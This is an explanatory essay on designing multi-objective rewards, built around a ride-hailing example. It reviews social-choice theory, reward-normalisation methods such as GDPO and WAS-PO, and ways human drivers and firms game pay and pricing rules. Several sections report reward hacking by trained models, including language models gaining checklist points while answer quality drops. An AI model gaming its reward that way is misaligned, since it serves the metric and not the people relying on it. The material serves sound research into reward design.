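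This happens because multiplication makes a small gain on a very low score very valuable. Suppose a country scores 0.01 for income and 0.50 for life expectancy. Raising the income score by 0.01 doubles the product. To double it through better health, the country would have to raise its life expectancy score to 1. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the switch to multiplication lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. He adds that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and that most users wouldn't realise how far the implied weight on longevity had fallen in poor countries.

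Francisco Rodríguez defended the index by arguing that these trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that calculating them was even "incorrect". Ravallion (2010) replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez also faulted the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. That criticism is hard to reconcile with his claim that trade-offs are irrelevant. Still, his defence has some merit for a league table, since a government is unlikely to shorten its citizens' lives to improve its ranking. It is much weaker for a reward, because training pushes a system towards any exchange that raises the reward, including ones its designer never considered.

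Correcting the trade-offs can make the rankings worse. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the index with the alternatives Ravallion recommended and finds that the alternatives have more sensible trade-offs but produce less sensible rankings of countries. A reward designer would benefit from checking both the trade-offs and the rankings, because an operator might accept $1 as the value of a ride when she sees it in a formula, then change her mind when she sees P4 ranked first.

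### Counting the same thing twice

Equal weights can also mislead when objectives overlap. Suppose the operator adds two terms to the reward, the number of requests accepted and the number of passengers who reach their destination. If both nearly always equal the number of rides, she has counted rides three times. Each weight is still 1, but a ride is now worth $3, and P3 beats P4 by 3,660 to 3,630.

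Decision analysts try to avoid this by separating fundamental objectives, which people value for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. According to an article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, scoring both kinds together is double counting. On this view, whether N belongs in the class reward depends on why the designer included it. If the company wants rides only because they bring in fares, F already covers them. If she included N because people need to get to work or to a doctor, N is a separate benefit and she should count it, even though fares and rides often rise together.

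Correlation between two objectives doesn't by itself prove that a reward counts the same thing twice. If riders' mobility and drivers' income both matter, a policy that improves both is better in two ways.

### Why changing a weight may change nothing

Engineers who train language models often reward several things at once, such as correctness, brevity and correct formatting. In GRPO, a popular training method, the model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm adds up the rewards for each. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

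Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards before rescaling the total can hide differences between responses. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second response earns both rewards. GDPO instead rescales each reward separately before adding them, so the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response earns both. When they trained a small model to use software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

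Even after rescaling, the weights did not behave as expected. In a mathematics experiment, the model earned one point for a correct answer and one for using no more than 4,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With equal weights, the length reward, which was easier to learn, reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for a larger model. The share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

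Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two objectives. That may be right, but their results suggest that the weights were also working partly as intended. They tried a second reward that gave the point for length only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Gaining 4.6 points of accuracy while losing 12.1 points on length raises the original weighted sum only if the weight on length is below 4.6/12.1, or about 0.38. Judging by these test scores, a model trained with a weight of 0.5 should still have kept its answers short, because halving the weight didn't lower it enough for a different policy to score higher.

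The conditional reward also made the weight easier to use, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers. But the conditional reward is no longer a weighted sum of the two original rewards, because the value of a short answer depends on whether it is correct.

Rescaling by the spread of results makes each unit count for more when the range is narrow, so it can give too much influence to an objective the model has nearly mastered. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses whose scores on one objective differ by only about 0.05, which the paper treats as noise. Rescaling turns these differences into advantages as large as 1.41, while a real difference on the other objective produces an advantage of 1.73. When the advantages for the two objectives are added, the noise reverses the order of two responses.

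He and colleagues give more weight to objectives on which the responses' scores still vary widely relative to their average. In their tool-use tests, adding this weighting to GDPO raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for a smaller model and 1.0 for a larger one. Without it, GDPO did slightly worse than GRPO with the larger model, 35.6% against 36.3%, so GDPO's advantage over GRPO may depend on the task and the training setup.

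Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, consider reward weights too unreliable to control trade-offs. They train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies when the model writes its response. Users still choose weights, but they can see the effect at once and adjust the weights without retraining.

### Correcting for correlated rewards

A correction for overlap can do more harm than the overlap itself. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that when rewards rise and fall together, the variation they share enters the sum once for each of them. They split the rescaled rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. A weighted sum then gives these components the weights

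effective weights = Σ^(1/2)w

where w is the list of weights the designer chose and Σ is the table of correlations between the rewards. Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix that produces Σ when multiplied by itself.

If two rewards have a correlation of 0.64 and the designer gives them weights of 1 and 0.5, the effective weights are about 1.11 and 0.81. The second reward then counts for 73% as much as the first, instead of the intended 50%. If we draw the chosen weights and the effective weights as two arrows on a graph, the arrows point 9.6° apart, which is the angle Olaleye and colleagues report for a tool-use task with two rewards. The angle was 16.0° with three rewards and 20.7° with four. The correlations were high largely because they set up the task so that a response with no credit for accuracy also got none for format, length or structure.

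Whether the angle measures an error depends on what the designer meant by the weights. If she meant that a ride is worth as much as a dollar of fares, then F + N is correct however closely fares and rides move together. A correction makes sense only if she wanted to weight the part of each objective that the others don't cover. Olaleye and colleagues make this distinction clearly and adopt the second meaning.

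Their method, WAS-PO, multiplies the rescaled rewards by the inverse of Σ^(1/2) before adding them, so that the components receive the chosen weights. But this can give one of the original rewards a negative weight. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the weight on the second turns negative once the correlation exceeds

2ab/(a² + b²)

In a mathematics test, the weights were 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the requested format, so the correction would make the format weight negative if the correlation between the two rewards rose above 0.55. Only correct answers could earn the format reward, and early in training the correlation was about 0.98. At that level, the correction changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer in the wrong format had a higher advantage than a correct answer in the right one. During training, the model learned to leave out the requested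 format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy continued to rise.

A ride-hailing company could run into the same problem if it gave rides a lower weight than fares and the two were closely correlated. The corrected reward would then favour policies with fewer rides. This reversal can't happen with two equally weighted rewards, because their correlation would have to exceed 1.

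WAS-PO had mixed results elsewhere. With three and four rewards in the tool-use task, it reached training rewards 3.8% and 3.9% higher than GDPO's, but accuracy on new questions didn't improve, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. WAS-PO also changed how the rewards were rescaled, and Olaleye and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately in these settings. They recommend merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing or leaving them uncorrected, and merging is the obvious solution for the operator who has counted rides three times.

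### The statistical defence of equal weights

In the best-known defence of equal weights, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that people who predict an outcome from several measures often do well by putting the measures on a common scale and adding them. For example, a university might predict applicants' performance from their grades and test scores. It could estimate the best weight for each from the records of past students, but those estimates would partly reflect chance patterns in the records. Equal weights avoid that problem, and Dawes found that they often predicted new cases about as well as the estimated weights, and better than experts relying on their own judgement.

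A ride-hailing company could use his advice to predict which drivers will quit. It might rescale each driver's unpaid waiting time, recent fall in income and number of complaints, then add them up. If the predictions were poor, the company would find out within a few months and could try other weights.

Choosing a reward is a different problem because no later outcome shows what a ride was worth. The company can observe that P4 provides 40 fewer rides than P1 and collects $300 more. Further data could make those figures more accurate, but wouldn't determine whether the operator should give up 40 rides for $300.

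Dawes's result also depends on the measures being mostly positively correlated. Students with good grades tend to have good test scores, so a moderate change in the weights has little effect on who ranks highest. When objectives conflict, the weights can matter much more. Among P1, P3 and P4, policies with more rides have lower fares. Raising the value of a ride from $2 to $3 changes the winner from P4 to P3, which more than doubles the number of rides and cuts the fare from $30 to $12.25.

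## How a combined reward is gamed

Gaming a reward means raising the measured score without serving the purpose behind it. A ride-hailing operator may settle what a ride is worth and still find that her reward rises while the service gets worse. The learning system can game the reward by finding policies that score well for reasons its designer never intended. A company can also game a formula that a city uses to regulate it, and drivers can game the rules that set their pay.

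### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have long studied this problem in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output. They argue that most jobs combine several tasks, some harder to measure than others, and that a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest. For example, critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

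Suppose a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for each unit of the first task is

bonus = B₁ − k·B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of each task, and k is the amount of the second task that the worker gives up for each extra unit of the first. If an extra trip is worth $10 to a company, but a driver who hurries to fit it in gives up half a unit of careful driving worth $12 a unit, the bonus should be $4. If careful driving is worth more than $20 a unit, the company should pay her to make fewer trips. When two tasks help each other, k is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁. It should be smaller when the measurement is unreliable and the worker dislikes risk.

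The paper's most extreme case is a home renovation. The owner can check whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of it. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so the owner can ask him to work both quickly and carefully. If she offers even a small bonus for speed, he loses bonus money for every hour he spends on careful work, so he spends all his time on speed. A fixed fee is therefore better. This result depends on the contractor being indifferent between the tasks. A contractor who took pride in his work would probably stay careful if the bonus was small.

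A learning system has no such pride, and it would learn nothing from a fixed fee because the reward would never change. Two other ideas in the paper transfer more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for incentives, so an operator who can't decide how much to penalize a long wait might forbid waits above some limit. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another. The dispatcher could match cars with riders while people decide on commissions and recruitment, because the class reward is a poor measure of how those decisions affect drivers.

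### What the class reward leaves out

The class reward leaves out riders' fares and waiting time, as well as drivers' fuel and repair costs and unpaid waiting time.

Recruitment shows how much this can hide. Take a service with 100 drivers that provides 150 rides an hour at $20 each and keeps a 25% commission. The company recruits another 50 drivers. If ridership doesn't change, the drivers' combined earnings stay at $2,250 and the reward stays at 3,150, but hourly pay falls from $22.50 to $15. Suppose instead that shorter waits attract six more rides an hour, and that each driver spends $6 an hour on running a car:

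| | 100 drivers | 150 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per hour | 150 | 156 |
| Company earnings | $750 | $780 |
| Drivers' combined earnings | $2,250 | $2,340 |
| Reward | 3,150 | 3,276 |
| Hourly pay per driver | $22.50 | $15.60 |
| Hourly pay after costs | $16.50 | $9.60 |

Recruitment now raises the reward. The drivers collect $90 more between them but spend $300 more on their cars, so as a group they are $210 an hour worse off. Recruitment might still be a good idea, since riders wait less and the new drivers may have had no other work. But the reward doesn't take any of this into account.

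*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to omitted objectives when a system keeps optimising. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could reduce it a little further to gain more of an attribute in its objective.

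Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, no attribute can fall below 0, and the system passes through these states:

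| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Middle | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 and 7.1 | 0 and 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early improvement is real, so designers who evaluate the system halfway through would conclude that the objective works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the total can become as low as you like under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it takes.

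Ride-hailing has some protection against this. Riders who wait too long cancel, which lowers the ride count, and drivers who earn too little eventually leave. The reward therefore discourages waits long enough, and pay low enough, to drive people away. It gives the least protection to people with no alternative, such as a night worker with no bus home, because they put up with the worst service without affecting the score.

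One remedy in the paper is to require the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but somebody has to know which attributes the objective omits. Another remedy is to revise the objective regularly so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. This is guaranteed to help only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. For example, an operator could add waiting time to the reward when waits became too long and remove it later. She would have to measure waits all along to know when to do this, which is a good reason to report figures that aren't in the reward.

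Adding every missing objective might not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds that optimisation can still end in catastrophe when the system's reward includes every attribute people care about. For example, a reward could include waiting time but penalise the fortieth minute no more than the first.

### When is an imperfect reward safe?

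*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a designer can safely maximise a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. It defines two rewards as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the first reward while lowering the second.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot prefers cleaning only the attic to cleaning the other two, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a result that the owner likes less. Leaving out the kitchen is safe because the owner values it no more than either of the rooms the proxy rewards.

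That safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Under the second proxy, always cleaning only the attic scores 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on average. The proxy ranks the attic policy higher, although it gives the owner only 1 clean room and the other policy gives an average of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. If the policies include all those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This still holds when only policies close to the highest proxy score are considered. In a weighted sum, even a small error in the value of a ride can therefore make the reward hackable.

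The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never find it, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless cases, such as when a very good policy has a low proxy score but the system is unlikely to discover that policy. For any finite list of policies that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists, even if it isn't easy to find. An operator choosing among four tested policies therefore faces less risk of hacking than one whose system searches through every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before releasing it.

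*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when training on a proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than a base policy. A ride-hailing company could use its current dispatcher as the base policy, but it would still need evidence of true performance that is independent of the proxy, perhaps from surveys of riders and drivers.

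### Easy points in language-model training

Engineers who train language models often use a checklist as the reward. Another model, the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each item, and the usual score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy items can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a medical checklist gives 5 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and 2 points each for a polite tone, a clear layout, a summary and an offer of further help. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but meets every other item scores 8/13, or 0.62. An answer that includes the ambulance and has a clear layout but meets no other item scores 7/13, or 0.54.

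*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how training a model on a checklist-based reward affects the quality of its answers. Language models acting as judges compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model when they used the checklist, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they rated five aspects of quality from 1 to 7 without it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points. It fell by only 0.95 points when the model was trained with a stronger verifier, so some of the damage came from the weaker verifier accepting answers it should have rejected. But even a verifier that applies the checklist correctly can't protect qualities missing from it, such as factual precision, relevance and brevity.

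Changing the weights may not help the objective the designer wants to protect. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two language models were trained to produce business process diagrams using a reward with several parts. With Qwen2.5, every unequal set of weights made the diagrams more useful to readers but worse at following the notation's rules, whichever quality the weights favoured. Llama 3.1, the smaller model, went from mostly following the rules to mostly breaking them. The paper suggests that when one part of the reward dominates, the model learns mainly from how its answers differ on that part, and they may already be too similar to provide much guidance.

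*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same risk in a reward for a model that uses software tools. The reward gave points for correct answers and also for relying on evidence, keeping costs low, avoiding redundant steps and taking valid actions. The points for good conduct did not depend on a correct answer, so the model could collect them while its accuracy fell.

One remedy is to make the easy points conditional. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes grouping items so that an answer gets credit only if it meets every item in a group, and Liu and colleagues raised accuracy by rewarding short answers only when they were correct. A dispatcher could similarly earn a point for a ride only if the car arrived within 10 minutes. But it would then earn no point for sending a car to a rider 11 minutes away, which would create an incentive to ignore her. The operator would also need to penalise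 refused requests.

### New York's minimum-pay formula

Companies can game a formula too, when a city writes it. In February 2019, New York City introduced minimum pay for drivers who work through the large ride-hailing apps, aiming for $17.22 an hour after expenses. For an ordinary trip, a company had to pay at least

minimum pay in dollars = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) / U

where U, the utilisation rate, is the share of drivers' time on the app that they spend on trips. The city initially set U at 58% for the whole industry, so a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles paid at least $23.

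Dividing by U compensates drivers for time between trips and discourages the kind of recruitment that the class reward favours. If companies add drivers without adding rides, U falls, and once the city updates the rate, the companies pay more for every trip.

However, drivers' time on the app doesn't include time when the app won't let them log in. In June 2019, Lyft began restricting access when demand was low, and Uber did the same that September. Drivers reported widespread lockouts by both companies again in 2024.

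Suppose drivers spend 100 hours at work, 58 of them on trips. If the companies lock them out of the app for 10 of the 42 waiting hours, the recorded U rises to 58/90, or 64.4%, which lowers the minimum for the $23 trip to $20.70. Pay per recorded hour stays the same, but drivers who wait in their cars for the app to reopen still work 100 hours and earn 10% less.

The companies could reply that the formula was meant to reduce idle time, and that limiting access does so. This is fair if a locked-out driver goes home or finds other work. If she waits in her car, she is still idle, but the time is no longer recorded. To learn which happens more often, the city would need data on the hours when drivers tried to log in and couldn't.

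In 2025 the city raised the minimum rates and limited lockouts. With a shared utilisation rate, one company's idle drivers can raise its rival's costs. Giving each company its own rate would stop this, but each company would then keep the whole benefit of its own lockouts, so it would have more reason to use them.

A cap on the number of drivers deals with excessive recruitment more directly. New York stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing vehicles in 2018. But a cap shuts out people who want to drive, and may force them to rent a car from someone who already has a licence.

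### Drivers who create a shortage

Surge pricing raises fares when drivers are scarce, which gives drivers a reason to create a shortage. Suppose a zone has 20 requests and 20 free drivers, and the fare is $10. The platform raises fares by the percentage of requests that the available drivers can't cover. If 10 drivers log off together, half the requests are uncovered and the fare rises to $15. The 10 drivers then log back in, and all 20 serve the same riders at the higher fare.

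The riders pay $100 more for the same rides and get them later. The class reward still rises by 100, so it would give a dispatcher trained on it no incentive to prevent the manipulation.

Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, review the research on such behaviour, including a 2020 paper by Schröder and colleagues that used data from 137 locations around the world to study unusual shortages of drivers under dynamic pricing. A shortage doesn't prove that drivers planned it, since many of them may have finished work or gone elsewhere at the same time. Coordinating is also difficult, because a driver who stays online while the others log off can take a passenger immediately and may still benefit from the surge.

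But drivers may not need to coordinate. Wang and Fielbaum describe a model by Yu, Ma and Wierman in which drivers log off when prices are low and return after they rise. No driver gains by changing behavior alone, and prices rise and fall in cycles. A minimum price removes the cycles in this model, but on quiet evenings it also prevents cheaper trips that some riders would take and some drivers would gladly provide.

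A cap on surge prices makes manipulation less profitable. If the fare in our example couldn't rise by more than 20%, creating a shortage would add $2 to each fare instead of $5. But the cap would also apply after a concert or during a storm, when a higher price might bring in drivers who are needed. Other researchers have proposed bonuses or a freeze period. A freeze presumably makes drivers who log off wait before they can return, which would also penalise a driver who had stopped for lunch.

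### Drivers who read the rules

Drivers can exploit a rule more easily if they know it, and a new EU law will require platforms to explain their main rules to drivers in plain language. Wang and Fielbaum tested what might happen if drivers gave these explanations to an AI assistant. They simulated a day in Manhattan with 500 drivers and 52,461 ride requests sampled from taxi records of 23 March 2016. A language model made each driver's decisions, with instructions to maximise that driver's net income.

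The platform in the simulation paid idle drivers to move to other zones. Under a reactive policy, it sent them to zones where it had just lost requests, using as little travel time as possible. Under an anticipatory policy, it forecast demand and made an offer only when it expected the move to bring in more commission than it cost. Wang and Fielbaum ran each policy with the rules hidden and with the rules disclosed.

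| Effect of disclosing the rules | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offers that drivers accepted | from 22% to 75% | from 19% to 73% |
| Platform profit | −3.7% | +0.2% |
| Daily income per driver | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |
| Share of requests served | −0.2 points | +0.3 points |

Drivers declined about 80% of offers when they didn't know the rules and about 25% when they did. Disclosing the rules cost the platform money under the reactive policy. With the rules hidden, many drivers declined an offer and then moved without pay, often to places where the platform had wanted to send someone. With the rules disclosed, they accepted payment to go. The platform paid about $3,400 a day more in compensation and earned $2,000 less in commission. It paid almost half of the extra compensation after 8 pm, when the policy was still sending drivers to zones that had been busy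 earlier but now had few new requests.

The drivers did what the platform offered to pay them for, so it would be unfair to accuse them of gaming. The problem was the reactive policy, which paid for moves whether or not they were likely to be useful. Compared with a fleet that obeyed every instruction, the self-interested drivers raised profit under both policies. Under the anticipatory policy, driver income, profit and the share of requests served each rose by about 10–12%.

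The policy also affected drivers without an assistant. When 100 of the 500 drivers used the language model and the rest followed instructions, the assisted drivers gained $7 to $21 a day under the reactive policy, while the others lost about $3 to $5. Under the anticipatory policy, the assisted drivers gained $87 to $90 and the others gained $2 to $3. The assisted drivers moved out of quiet zones and served riders the platform would otherwise have missed, so their gains didn't have to come from other drivers.

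These results may depend on which language model makes the decisions. In a smaller simulation with ten drivers, disclosure under the reactive policy lowered the platform's profit with one language model and raised it with another. Wang and Fielbaum didn't compare the decisions with those of human drivers, and they kept passenger demand fixed.

The study also doesn't test coordinated log-offs, because the simulated drivers couldn't go offline and had no memory beyond a short record of recent events. In the small simulation, the disclosed rules stated that rejecting a passenger could raise the next fare in the zone, but drivers almost never used this simpler way to push up fares. A driver who rejects a $10 trip to raise the next fare loses the $10, and the higher fare may go to another driver.

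Wang and Fielbaum conclude that platforms should design policies so that the moves drivers choose for themselves are the ones the platform wants. They cite earlier work that attempts this with fares. Garg and Nazerzadeh showed that a surge that multiplies every fare encourages drivers to be selective about which trips they accept. At 1.5 times the normal price, a $10 trip pays an extra $5 and a $40 trip an extra $20, so a driver may reject short trips while the surge lasts. Garg and Nazerzadeh derived a different surge payment that removes this incentive. Ma, Fang and Parkes designed prices under which accepting every trip is each driver's best choice, provided the others accept theirs.

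This seems a better approach than floors or freeze periods, because drivers lose nothing by cooperating and the platform can safely publish its rules. But the platform needs good forecasts to set the right prices. Even with a guarantee that no driver gains by rejecting a trip on her own, twenty drivers might still gain by logging off together.

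## Whether the three principles can be satisfied together

A ride-hailing platform could set prices that no driver can exploit and still have to decide whom its service should benefit. The Harvard slides raise the question of whether the reward designs they cover are incompatible, and the same question applies to the three fairness principles. It is easy to construct a case in which maximin, total benefit and equal gains lead to different choices. This may not matter to an operator if one of her actual options is best under all three. Even if none is, there may still be a reasonable rule that gives some weight to each principle.

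### One decision with three answers

Suppose three groups of drivers have utilities of 10, 30 and 50 on a common scale, and the operator can change the dispatching rules in three ways:

| Option | Utilities | Lowest utility | Total | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 15, 31, 51 | 15 | 97 | 5, 1, 1 |
| O2 | 11, 40, 60 | 11 | 111 | 1, 10, 10 |
| O3 | 13, 33, 53 | 13 | 99 | 3, 3, 3 |

O1 is the best option under maximin, O2 under total benefit and O3 under equal gains. The table already contains all the information needed to apply the three principles, so more data about the drivers wouldn't remove the disagreement.

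The operator could satisfy all three principles if she found a change that gave the groups utilities of 20, 40 and 60, because the lowest utility would be 20, the total would be 120 and each group would gain 10. It therefore makes sense to look for better options before arguing about principles, although she will eventually reach a point where helping one group harms another.

The principles also agree about a class of simple problems. Suppose three drivers with no other income share $90, and each driver's utility is the square root of their income. Equal shares give each driver a utility of 5.5, for a total of 16.4. Shares of $40, $30 and $20 reduce the total to 16.3 and the worst-off driver's utility to 4.5. Equal shares are best under all three principles because the amount of money is fixed, everyone gets the same utility from the same income, each extra dollar adds less utility than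 the one before, and everyone starts from the same position. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, call this tendency towards equal incomes an attractive feature of adding utilities.

Changing one condition can make the principles lead to different divisions. The divisions of Ruth and Omar's travel credit differed so much because a dollar took Ruth four times as far as Omar. Different starting amounts can have a similar effect. Suppose two drivers already have $16 and $64, so their utilities are 4 and 8, and they share a $20 bonus. Maximin and total benefit both give the whole bonus to the poorer driver. Equal gains gives her $6.87 and the richer driver $13.13, because he needs more money to gain the same amount of utility.

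### Which comparisons can the planner make?

D'Aspremont and Gevers looked for the premises that lead to one principle rather than another. They considered a planner who ranks outcomes using people's utilities, and compared total benefit with leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the next worst-off person. Both rules satisfy four premises:

- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two outcomes.
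- An outcome is better if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.
- It doesn't matter which person has which utility.
- People who are equally well off under both options don't affect the choice between them.

The rules differ in what the planner can compare. Suppose she can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of well-being. She may know that a change does Ana twice as much good as it does Ben, but not which is better off. Adding a constant to all of Ana's utilities then doesn't change the planner's comparisons, because Ana's gains and losses stay the same.

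One policy might give Ana 2 and Ben 10, and another might give Ana 5 and Ben 7. Subtracting 2 from both of Ana's utilities and 7 from both of Ben's turns the policies into (0, 3) and (3, 0), which are identical except for the names. The planner must therefore be indifferent between them, and so between the original policies, which both total 12. By repeating these steps, she can show the same for any two outcomes with equal totals, however many people there are. If one outcome has a higher total, she must prefer it, because the extra utility could be spread so that everyone was better off than in the other outcome. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted this result from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty.

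Suppose instead that the planner can compare levels but not gains, so she knows who is worse off but not by how much. She can then replace the utilities in the table with any other numbers in the same order. O1's utilities of 15, 31 and 51 might become 10, 31 and 51, while O2's 11, 40 and 60 become 0, 32 and 52. O2's total was 14 higher than O1's, but now it is 8 lower. The planner therefore can't use total benefit, but she can still use maximin, which ranks O1 above O2 with either set of numbers.

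Suppose Ana is worse off than Ben under both of two options, and they prefer different ones. A planner who can't compare gains can't distinguish a case where Ana would gain 1 from a case where she would gain 1,000. The planner must therefore resolve all such conflicts in the same way, always for the worse-off person or always for the better-off person. Always favouring the better-off leads to a rule called leximax, which hardly anyone would defend, so the planner ends up with leximin, which always favours the worse-off.

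According to Bosmans and Ooghe, Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion under which names don't matter, every improvement counts, and these two-person conflicts are always settled in favour of the worse-off person. Hammond's *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) showed that a planner who compares levels and settles two-person conflicts this way must also use leximin for larger conflicts, such as the earlier one between the poor driver and the ten richer ones.

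If a planner can compare neither levels nor gains, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any rule satisfying the first two premises always follows one person's preferences.

Needing less information is a poor reason for a company to adopt leximin. The company may be able to rank its drivers by income without knowing how much another fare would help each of them, but a rough estimate of that benefit would usually be better than letting a gain of unknown size outweigh every loss. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought any such advantage in information was illusory once the planner could compare people at all, though they may have underestimated how much easier it is to rank incomes than to estimate benefits.

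### When both comparisons are possible

D'Aspremont and Gevers ended by asking which other rules would satisfy their premises if the planner could compare both levels and gains. Gevers and Deschamps (1978) answered this in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*. When both can be compared, the ranking must stay the same if the planner adds the same constant to everyone's utility or multiplies everyone's utility by the same positive number. According to *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2001), a planner who accepts the premises and has at least three people to consider must use leximin, leximax or a weighted sum. If names don't matter, the weights are equal, so a planner who rejects leximax must choose between leximin and total benefit. The theorem doesn't determine how to rank outcomes with equal totals.

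Another premise, continuity, can settle the choice. Maskin used it in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* to help derive total benefit for a planner who can make both comparisons. Continuity implies that a sufficiently small change in the utilities should not overturn a clear preference. Leximin violates this because it ranks (2, 100) above (2, 3) but ranks (2.001, 3) above (2, 100), so an increase of 0.001 for the worst-off person reverses the ranking.

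This is a serious problem for a company that can only estimate its drivers' well-being, because a tiny measurement error could determine its policy. A defender of leximin could reply that anyone who requires continuity has already assumed that leximin is wrong, because giving someone absolute priority means letting even a tiny benefit to that person decide the matter.

Equal gains is excluded because it depends on where people started, which isn't part of either outcome. If the three groups had started at 10, 26 and 46, equal gains would have selected O1 instead of O3, but the outcomes selected by maximin and total benefit would not have changed.

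However, the planner could apply the theorem to people's gains instead of their utilities. Adding up gains ranks the options the same way as adding up utilities, because the starting total is the same for every option. Leximin now favours whoever has gained least, so it chooses an equal division of gains when one is possible and nobody could gain more without someone else gaining less. So the theorem leaves someone who thinks only gains matter with a choice between total benefit and a version of equal gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the numbers could also measure Rawls's primary goods or Sen's capabilities, so changing what the planner measures doesn't avoid the theorem.

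### What a blend has to give up

A rule can give weight to both the total and the worst-off person if it breaks one of the premises. One such rule adds everyone's utilities and then adds the lowest utility again. Suppose policy P gives Ana 4 and Ben 20, policy Q gives Ana 8 and Ben 15, and neither policy affects a third driver, Cara. If Cara has a utility of 0, P scores 24 + 0 = 24 and Q scores 23 + 0 = 23. If she has 30, P scores 54 + 4 = 58 and Q scores 53 + 8 = 61. The choice between P and Q therefore depends on Cara's utility, even though it is the same under both.

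This seems reasonable to give up. When Cara has nothing, Ana isn't the worst-off driver, and her need may be less urgent by comparison. Giving it up could be awkward in dispatching, though, because a decision about two drivers might depend on the earnings of a third on the other side of the city. Rules that weight people by rank, with the largest weight for the worst-off, also let unaffected people influence the choice.

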